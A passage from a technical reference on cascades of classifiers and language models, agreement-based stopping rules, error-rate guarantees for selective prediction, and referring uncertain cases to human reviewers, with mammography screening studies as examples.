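The optimal rule above assumes that the system must answer every input. If the system can reject predictions, running a second network on the least confident inputs may be a poor use of computation. Suppose the system accepts the most confident 60% of its predictions. It will probably reject an input in the bottom 10% and accept one in the top 10%, even after running a second network. The second network is most likely to change the decision for inputs near the acceptance threshold.

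Xia and Bouganis therefore run the second network only on inputs within a window around the first network's threshold for the desired error rate or coverage. The window extends 10 percentiles on either side, so it contains 20% of the inputs. In the example, these are the inputs between the 30th and 50th percentiles of confidence. For these inputs, the system averages the two networks' outputs. The researchers then choose a new acceptance threshold, since some scores now come from one network and others from two.

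A cascade of two EfficientNet-B2 networks had similar coverage to a single B4 at 5% risk, while using less than 30% of the computation. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| System | Coverage at 5% risk | Operations per image | Time per image on a CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 4.09 billion | 39.7 ms |
| Ensemble of two | 57.5% | 8.18 billion | 84.2 ms |
| Window cascade | 57.0% | 4.91 billion | 50.6 ms |

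The cascade achieved about 85% of the ensemble's gain with 20% more computation than a single network. An ordinary cascade is much less efficient for this purpose because, at a coverage of about 54%, it would have to run more networks on the 46% of inputs below the acceptance threshold before it reached those just above it.

The window improves results only near the threshold it was built for, so a user who wants a different error rate needs a new window. Accuracy over all inputs also improves less than with an ordinary cascade, because many of the least confident mistakes stay uncorrected.

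Unfamiliar inputs can slow the system down. When Xia and Bouganis mixed ImageNet photographs with an equal number from unknown classes, the cascade lost its advantage in some tests, probably because many of the unfamiliar images fell inside the window. Recalculating the percentiles on the mixed images restored it. This recalculation requires only the confidence scores, not labels.

### Agreement among small models

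A cascade can also use agreement between models to decide when to run larger ones. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) places a small ensemble at each stage. The cascade stops if a large enough share of the ensemble's members choose the same answer, and otherwise moves on to larger models. Votes are useful when a commercial language model returns text without probabilities. When the models' scores are available, the cascade can instead use the average score of the majority answer.

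Kolawole and colleagues call a stopping rule safe if the small models rarely agree on a wrong answer. Let ε be the share of all inputs on which the small models agree strongly enough to stop but are wrong. The cascade's other errors come from the large model on the inputs it receives, so the cascade's error rate is at most ε plus the large model's error rate on all inputs. The error rate among the early answers can be higher than ε. For example, if ε is 2% and the cascade stops early on half of the inputs, 4% of the early answers are wrong.

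The small models also cost something. Suppose k of them run one after another, each at a fraction γ of the large model's cost, and the cascade passes on a share r of inputs. The average cost, relative to the large model, is

kγ + r

If a cascade first runs three models that each cost a fifth as much as the large one, it saves money only if it passes fewer than 40% of inputs to the large model. If each costs a fiftieth as much, the limit rises to 94%.

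In most of their tests, Kolawole and colleagues found that agreement-based cascades were one or two percentage points more accurate than the confidence cascades of Wang and colleagues for the same number of operations. This comparison favours agreement because it counts a small ensemble as needing no more operations than one member. That is reasonable for waiting time if the members run in parallel, but not for total computation. In a separate test with commercial language models from 2024, at that year's prices, agreement-based cascades cost 2 to 25 times less than other cascade methods at similar accuracy.

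Gambella, Pittorino and colleagues (2026), in *SQUAD*, require both agreement and confidence. Three networks run in parallel, each with three exits. At each exit, the networks vote in order of computational cost until two agree. The method then takes the top probabilities of the n agreeing networks and calculates a cautious estimate of their mean:

lower bound = mean − t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of those probabilities, and t is the multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound. The system stops if the lower bound exceeds a threshold. If the bound is too low or all three networks disagree, the networks continue to the next exit.

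If voting can stop after two matching predictions, the bound is calculated from only two numbers, and t is 6.31. Top probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95 then give a bound of 0.84, while 0.96 and 0.96 give 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, voting stops for the second pair but continues for the first, even though the first has a higher mean. The rule therefore penalises differences in confidence heavily, even when both networks are very confident in the same class.

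The table shows results on CIFAR-100. Operations on the slowest path roughly indicate waiting time, and total operations roughly indicate energy use.

| Method | Accuracy | Operations on the slowest path | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | 85.5% | 694 million | 2,014 million |
| SQUAD, lower bound | 82.2% | 303 million | 879 million |
| SQUAD, plain mean | 80.0% | 226 million | 657 million |
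| Single network with early exits | 79.3% | 312 million | 312 million |

SQUAD was more accurate than the single network with a similar waiting time, but it used 2.8 times as many operations in total. The networks also came from different automated searches, so the voting rule may not account for the whole difference in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the plain mean gave the same 97.0% accuracy as the lower bound, with slightly less computation.

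### When models fail together

Agreement between models is strong evidence that an answer is correct only if the models rarely make the same mistake. Suppose three models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, all three choose the same wrong answer on only 0.09% of questions, and their unanimous answers are wrong 0.17% of the time.

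Now suppose all three models share a misconception that leads them to the same wrong answer on 10% of questions, and their other errors are independent. Each model is still right 80% of the time, but unanimous answers are now wrong 13.7% of the time. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the chance that all members agree on one wrong answer the shared-error floor, because no measure of agreement can detect these errors.

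Language models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting provides no way to tell which one.

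Choosing better models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied language models as judges of other models' answers. Judges from different providers shared errors about as much as judges from the same one, so a developer can't assume that models from different companies are independent. Mixing leading commercial judges with openly available ones gave the most independent information.

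When the small models in a cascade agree on a wrong answer, stopping early lowers accuracy compared with always using the large model only if the large model would have been right. Developers can count these cases by running the large model on labelled examples even when the small models agree.

Errors that the cheap and expensive models share also limit how much a cascade can improve accuracy. A cascade can be more accurate than the expensive model only if it keeps answers that the cheap model gets right and the expensive one gets wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found few such cases. On six of seven sets of graded answers, one cheap judge's confidence separated its errors from its correct verdicts better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.70. But the errors it shared with other judges were most common among its most confident verdicts, which are the ones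 a cascade keeps.

### Cascades of language models

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from a pool of eight language models on five sets of questions and programming tasks. At the same budget, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points.

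Bouchard also derives a formula that explains why a score that detects errors well may still be a poor trigger. It gives the improvement in accuracy over passing on inputs at random, averaged over all possible shares passed on. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂,

average gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − ½)

AUROC₁ measures how well the first model's confidence separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC₂ measures how well the same score separates the second model's right and wrong answers. Suppose the models are right 60% and 80% of the time, and AUROC₁ is 0.8. If the score is unrelated to the second model's errors, AUROC₂ is 0.5 and the average gain is 7.2 points. If the score mainly reflects how hard a question is for both models, AUROC₂ might also be 0.8, and the gain falls to 2.4 points because the cascade would pass on many questions that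 the second model also gets wrong.

The same effect appeared in longer cascades with simulated scores. When the scores had an AUROC of 0.9 but did not reflect shared difficulty, adding a third model improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. The improvement disappeared when scores with the same AUROC reflected shared difficulty.

Bouchard compared two kinds of trigger for running the next model in a cascade. One kind predicts whether the current model is right. The other, which Jitkrittum and colleagues had proposed, predicts the gain from running the next model. The table shows how many percentage points two-model cascades gained over the best single model. Both learned triggers used a numerical representation of the question and answer.

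| Benchmark | Average token probability | Learned: is this answer right? | Learned: gain from the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 3.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 6.0 | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| MATH, competition problems | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| SimpleQA, short factual questions | 7.7 | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 6.6 | 4.7 | 7.3 |

Predicting the gain was clearly better than predicting correctness on four benchmarks and made no difference on MMLU. It beat the simple token probability on only three benchmarks, so a learned trigger isn't always worth the extra work.

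*Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (Warren and Dras, 2025) estimates the gain differently. A very small model predicts from the question how reliable the large model would be. A second predictor combines this estimate with signals from inside the small language model to identify questions that only the large model would get right. In a cascade of two Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, this method reduced the number of questions sent to the larger model by up to 42.5%. Some of the improvement came from the internal signals alone.

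Some small language models give no useful confidence signal. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), right and wrong answers had the same average token entropy, close to zero, so no threshold could separate them. Asking a model to state its confidence in words or numbers can work better. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) used stated confidence to decide which educational assessments a larger model should score. It used the cheapest threshold that kept kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, within 0.02 of the large model's value. With Claude models, this cascade cost 76% less than always using the large model and cut the median response time by 61%.

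Another option is to ask the small model the same question several times. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) grouped the repeated answers by meaning and measured how evenly they were spread across the groups. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, this score detected the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871. Using the score to choose which questions to send to the large model gave accuracy up to nine points higher than choosing at random, at the same cost.

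A high AUROC for detecting mistakes can still overstate the benefit of running the large model. The large model helps most on questions of medium difficulty, because both models tend to get easy questions right and very hard ones wrong. Pishehvar and colleagues also found that, on invented arithmetic problems, counting digits and operations, which doesn't require running a model, worked about as well as repeated sampling.

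Repeated sampling can also use more compute than it saves. If the small model answers every question ten times and the large model uses 12 times as much compute per answer, the cascade uses 10 + 12r times the compute of one small-model answer for each question, where r is the share of questions passed on. This is less than always using the large model only if the cascade passes on fewer than one question in six. The GSM8K models differed in size by about a factor of 12. The nine-point gain was over random selection in a cascade that had already generated the repeated answers, so it doesn't show that the cascade used less compute than the large model would have used on every question.

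## Using confidence to send cases to a person

A system can send its uncertain cases to a person instead of running another network. The threshold can be based on the costs of errors and reviews, a limit on the error rate, or the number of cases people have time to review. Each method requires something different from the confidence score. The benefit also depends on how well people do on the cases they receive.

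### Three ways to set the threshold

Suppose a review costs 1 unit, an accepted error costs 20, and the reviewer is always right. If a prediction has a chance q of being right, accepting it costs 20(1 − q) on average. Review is therefore cheaper when

1 − q > 1/20

so the system should refer every case with more than a 5% chance of error. If the top probability is calibrated, this means a threshold of 0.95. With an overconfident network, the rule accepts too much. If answers at 0.97 are right only 90% of the time, accepting one costs 2 on average, twice as much as reviewing it. Only calibration near the threshold matters, however. A score of 0.60 that should be 0.70 leads to a review either way.

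The costs are often hard to estimate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) instead lets the user set a limit on the error rate among accepted cases. The paper gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. The method requires labelled cases to find the threshold, but not calibration. It also needs a good ranking so that the system can accept many cases within the limit.

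A limit on the error rate applies to an average, so it can let through cases that the cost rule would refer to a person. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases each have a 1% chance of error and the other 100 each have a 30% chance. Accepting them all gives an expected error rate of 3.9%, which is within a 5% limit, but 30 of the 39 expected errors come from the 100 hard cases. At the costs above, accepting everything has an expected cost of 780, compared with 280 if the hard cases are referred.

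With a fixed review capacity, only the ranking matters. A clinic that can review 200 of 1,000 scans refers the 200 with the lowest confidence. This requires no labels, but without them the clinic doesn't know how many errors remain. Ties can make the ranking incomplete. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), which tests the confidence that AI models state when they read brain scans, points out that no threshold can separate answers with the same confidence. If 600 scans share the lowest value, the clinic has to choose 200 of them in some other way.

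### What a labelled sample can guarantee

Suppose a developer fixes a threshold in advance, then checks 300 accepted cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate among accepted cases were b, the chance of this would be (1 − b)^300. This equals 5% when b is 0.00994, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. Only accepted cases count toward the 300, so if the threshold accepts half of all cases, the developer needs about 600 labelled ones.

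Geifman and El-Yaniv use the general version of this bound. With k errors in m accepted cases and a permitted failure chance δ, the bound is the value of b that solves

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors when the true rate is b, and C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from m. Three errors in 300 cases give an observed error rate of 1% and a 95% bound of 2.6%. The bound holds regardless of the quality of the confidence score, but a poor score lowers the number of cases the system can accept.

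The calculation changes when a developer tries several thresholds and keeps the best. With a true error rate of 1%, a sample of 300 cases has no errors about 5% of the time. Over ten separate samples, the chance that at least one has no errors is about 40%. Thresholds tested on the same sample share many cases, so the chance rises less, but it still rises. *Answer or Defer?* deliberately picks the best threshold after seeing the outcomes, and warns that the resulting coverage is not guaranteed on new data.

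Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm sorts the labelled cases by confidence and tests a threshold in the middle. If the bound on the error rate is below the user's limit, the algorithm tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. It takes about log₂ m steps for m labelled cases, and divides δ by the number of steps. With 5,000 labelled cases there are 13 steps, so at 95% confidence, 300 error-free cases bound the error rate at 1.8%, compared with 1% for a single test. A 1% bound would require about 550 error-free cases.

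They tested the algorithm with the top softmax probability as the score and a failure chance of 0.1%. The table gives some results on images not used to choose the threshold.

| Network and dataset | Limit on error rate | Images accepted | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
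| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |

The error rate stayed below the bound in every test, but the published proof has a gap because it assumes fixed thresholds, while the algorithm picks each one using results from the same labels. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a threshold on one labelled set and testing it once on another.

The bound also requires independent cases. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) developed a system that dismisses mammograms without a radiologist. One of their collections has 26,988 images from 5,997 screening cases, or 4.5 per case. Counting the images of 300 error-free cases as 1,350 independent observations would lower the bound from 1% to 0.2% without any new evidence. They therefore gave each case its highest image score and calculated the bound over cases.

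A low error rate is also too weak a requirement for screening. According to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so a system that dismissed every mammogram would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Shafie and colleagues therefore also set targets for the share of cancers that must still reach a radiologist. With a target of 98%, their best method dismissed 19.7% of the cases in that collection. When they trained it on a different collection, it dismissed only 13.0%. Both results come from past mammograms, and the method did not affect any woman's care.

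Finally, the guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. In Rabanser and Papernot's analysis, sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled cases, but distribution shift adds a separate error that more labels from the old setting can't reduce. Shift can also send reviewers more cases than they can handle. When Sadib and colleagues applied their thyroid policy unchanged to images from another collection, it sent 83.7% of them to a radiologist. The only direct way to restore the guarantee is to label cases from the new setting.

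### Resetting the threshold after ensembling

A threshold chosen for one network doesn't carry over to an ensemble, because averaging lowers confidence. In the two-clue example, a threshold of 0.9 sends every case to review, although the networks agree on 68% of cases and are right on 94.1% of those.

A temperature of 0.5 raises the confidence of the agreed cases from 0.8 to 0.941, so the same cut-off of 0.9 now accepts them and refers the other 32%. This cut-off is suitable when one error is as bad as 10 reviews. Reviewing everything takes 100 reviews per 100 cases. After recalibration, the system refers 32 cases for review and accepts 4 errors, which are equivalent to 40 reviews, for a total of 72.

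Recalibration doesn't always reduce the number of reviews. If an error costs 20, the cut-off is 0.95 and the agreed cases still go to a person. This is right because accepting them would bring the total cost to 112.

A user with an error limit can keep the probabilities unchanged and move the cut-off to, say, 0.7, which produces the same split. They must still check the new cut-off on labelled cases, because any earlier guarantee applied to the cases that the single network accepted. If the clinic has a fixed review capacity, it only has to rank cases by their new scores and refer the lowest, as before.

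### When the reviewer makes mistakes

A real reviewer is sometimes wrong, and the cases that confuse a network may also be hard for people. Let e_m be the machine's chance of error on a case and e_h the person's. With the original costs, review is worthwhile when

20(e_m − e_h) > 1

so the person's chance of error must be more than 5 percentage points lower than the machine's. This is the same comparison as in a cascade, with a person in place of the second network.

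The benefit of referral depends on the reviewer's error rate on the referred cases, which can be higher than their average over all cases. Suppose a system refers 200 of 1,000 cases. Without referral, it would be wrong on 60 of those 200 and 16 of the other 800, for a total of 76 errors. If a radiologist with an overall error rate of 8% were also wrong on 8% of the referred cases, 32 errors would remain in total. If the radiologist were wrong on 25% of them because they are harder, 66 would remain. Above 30%, referral would add errors.

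Many evaluations count a referred error as a prevented one. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) reports the reduction in errors with and without this assumption for a system that classifies clinical notes. On past cases, the system accepted 72.3% of its predictions and referred about 861 of its 1,425 errors, which would reduce errors by 60.4% if reviewers corrected them all. If reviewers corrected only 70% of them, the reduction would be 42%. The 70% is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out any right answers that reviewers might change to wrong ones.

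People and machines can still do better together if they do poorly on different cases. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a comparison on past mammograms, in which the AI screened out normal cases and assisted radiologists with the rest. The combination detected 89.8% of cancers, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist and 84.6% for the AI alone. It also cleared more healthy women than either did alone.

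Simulations like these usually assume that people decide referred cases as they would if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. Each chose treatments for nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, based on real patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. When the system withheld a prediction from the remaining 134, it showed them a message saying that the model was deferring to them.

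The researchers compared decisions on the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong. The clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions. Withholding the predictions restored part of the lost accuracy. But the clinicians who knew that the AI had deferred left significantly more patients without a treatment they needed than when they worked without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had never used AI in their practice. It occurred even though all participants in this group had confirmed that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

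This experiment studied people and did not test confidence scores, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A confidence threshold would usually withhold many more correct predictions. On CIFAR-10, for example, more than half of the predictions that Hendrycks and Gimpel flagged were correct on average. The clinicians also always worked without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison with their earlier decisions.

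### Learning when to defer

If the reviewer's strengths differ from the machine's, a system can learn from examples which of the two should decide. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the classifier one extra output, "defer", alongside its ordinary classes. Training requires both the true label and the expert's own answer for each case. In its simplest form, the loss for a case with true class y is

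loss = −log p_y − a · log p_defer

where a is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The network thus gets credit for probability on the true class and, when the expert was right, for probability on deferring.

Consider many cases that look the same to the network. Let η_k be the share that belong to class k and h the share on which the expert is right. The average loss is lowest when

p_k = η_k / (1 + h) and p_defer = h / (1 + h)

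"Defer" is then the largest output exactly when h exceeds the largest η_k, meaning the expert is more likely to be right than the best possible classifier. If the most likely class has a probability of 0.70 and the expert is right 80% of the time, the output for that class is 0.39 and the output for "defer" is 0.44, so the system defers. Mozannar and Sontag's main result is that minimising their loss leads to the best possible division of cases between the classifier and the expert.

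That result assumes a network flexible enough to represent any rule. A real network can represent only some rules, and minimising this loss may miss a perfect division even when the network could represent one. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) introduced a loss that finds such a division, but left open whether it also had the earlier guarantee. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gave losses with both properties, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extended this work to choosing among several experts.

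These results concern the minimum of the loss and don't establish how many examples a system needs to get close to it. A rule fitted to one radiologist may also work poorly for another. Jabbour and colleagues' findings suggest that the answers experts gave without AI may not predict how they decide once they know a machine has deferred to them.

### Studies with radiologists

Much of the research on medical images only counts how many cases a threshold would reject. In *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*, a threshold of 0.8 accepted 80.8% of 2,303 past images, but the study did not send the rejected ones to a radiologist. The evidence from breast screening is stronger because many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so researchers can compare AI routing with that standard.

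Four large mammography studies differ in how much they let the AI decide. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the radiology society RSNA, describes a Dutch simulation by Verboom and colleagues. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a German study of AI in everyday use. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (cancer.fr, 2026) reproduces the abstract of AITIC, a Spanish trial. *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (ICT&health) covers MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden.

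| Study | Proposed routing | How the study tested it | Reduction in workload | Cancers the AI passed as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verboom and colleagues | AI decides when certain, two radiologists read the rest | Simulation on past mammograms | 38% of examinations | 1 |
| PRAIM | AI clears likely normal cases | AI in live use, but radiologists still read every case | 56.7% of examinations, if left unread | 45 |
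| AITIC | AI clears low-risk cases, two radiologists read the rest | Prospective, alongside standard reading | 63.6% of readings | 11 |
| MASAI | One radiologist reads low-risk cases, two read high-risk ones | Prospective, with random assignment | 44% of readings | None cleared unread |

The Dutch simulation comes closest to using a confidence threshold as this reference defines it. The AI gave each examination a cancer score and an uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region. With two outcomes, entropy gives the same ranking as the top probability. The other three studies used an estimate of cancer risk, so examinations that the AI confidently classified as cancer also went to radiologists.

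Verboom and colleagues set the thresholds on half of 41,469 examinations and tested them on the other half. The simulated strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled almost the same number of women. The AI separated cancers from healthy cases much better when it was certain (AUROC 0.96) than when it was uncertain (0.87). It would have confidently missed one cancer, in a breast that one of the two radiologists had also judged normal. According to RSNA, the AI alone would have made about 19% of the recall decisions, and it was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts.

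PRAIM included 461,818 women, and its radiologists chose when to use the AI. After adjustment for differences between the groups, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. The AI also alerted them to suspicious cases they had judged normal, and these alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues calculated, but did not test, that detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI if nobody had read the cases tagged normal.

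Skipping the examinations tagged normal would have saved about 46% of the reading time, less than the 56.7% in the table suggests. In the group with AI support, the radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on these examinations and 67 seconds on the others. The tags may have made the radiologists faster, in which case the saving compared with reading without AI would be larger.

AITIC tested the routing on 31,301 women as they came for screening. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and cleared those from 1 to 7. Every woman also had a standard reading by two radiologists without AI, which could still catch cancers in the examinations that the AI had cleared. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI strategy found 228 cancers and standard reading found 198. The share of women recalled for further tests rose from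 4.8% to 5.5% with the AI strategy, which was more than the trial allowed.

Among the 19,917 examinations that the AI cleared, standard reading found 11 cancers, or 0.55 per 1,000. The binomial bound described above puts the rate at no more than 0.9 per 1,000 with 95% confidence. Both figures cover only cancers that the radiologists could see at the time, because the trial could not assess those that appeared between screenings. Standard reading found another 13 cancers that the AI strategy missed. The AI had correctly sent these examinations to two radiologists, who read them with AI support and did not recall the women.

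MASAI allows a comparison of later cancers under the two strategies, because each woman received only one. Over two years of follow-up, 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 with standard double reading. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* describes the two rates as comparable. Every mammogram was still read by at least one radiologist, so the trial supports using AI to decide which mammograms need a second reader, but it did not test leaving any unread.
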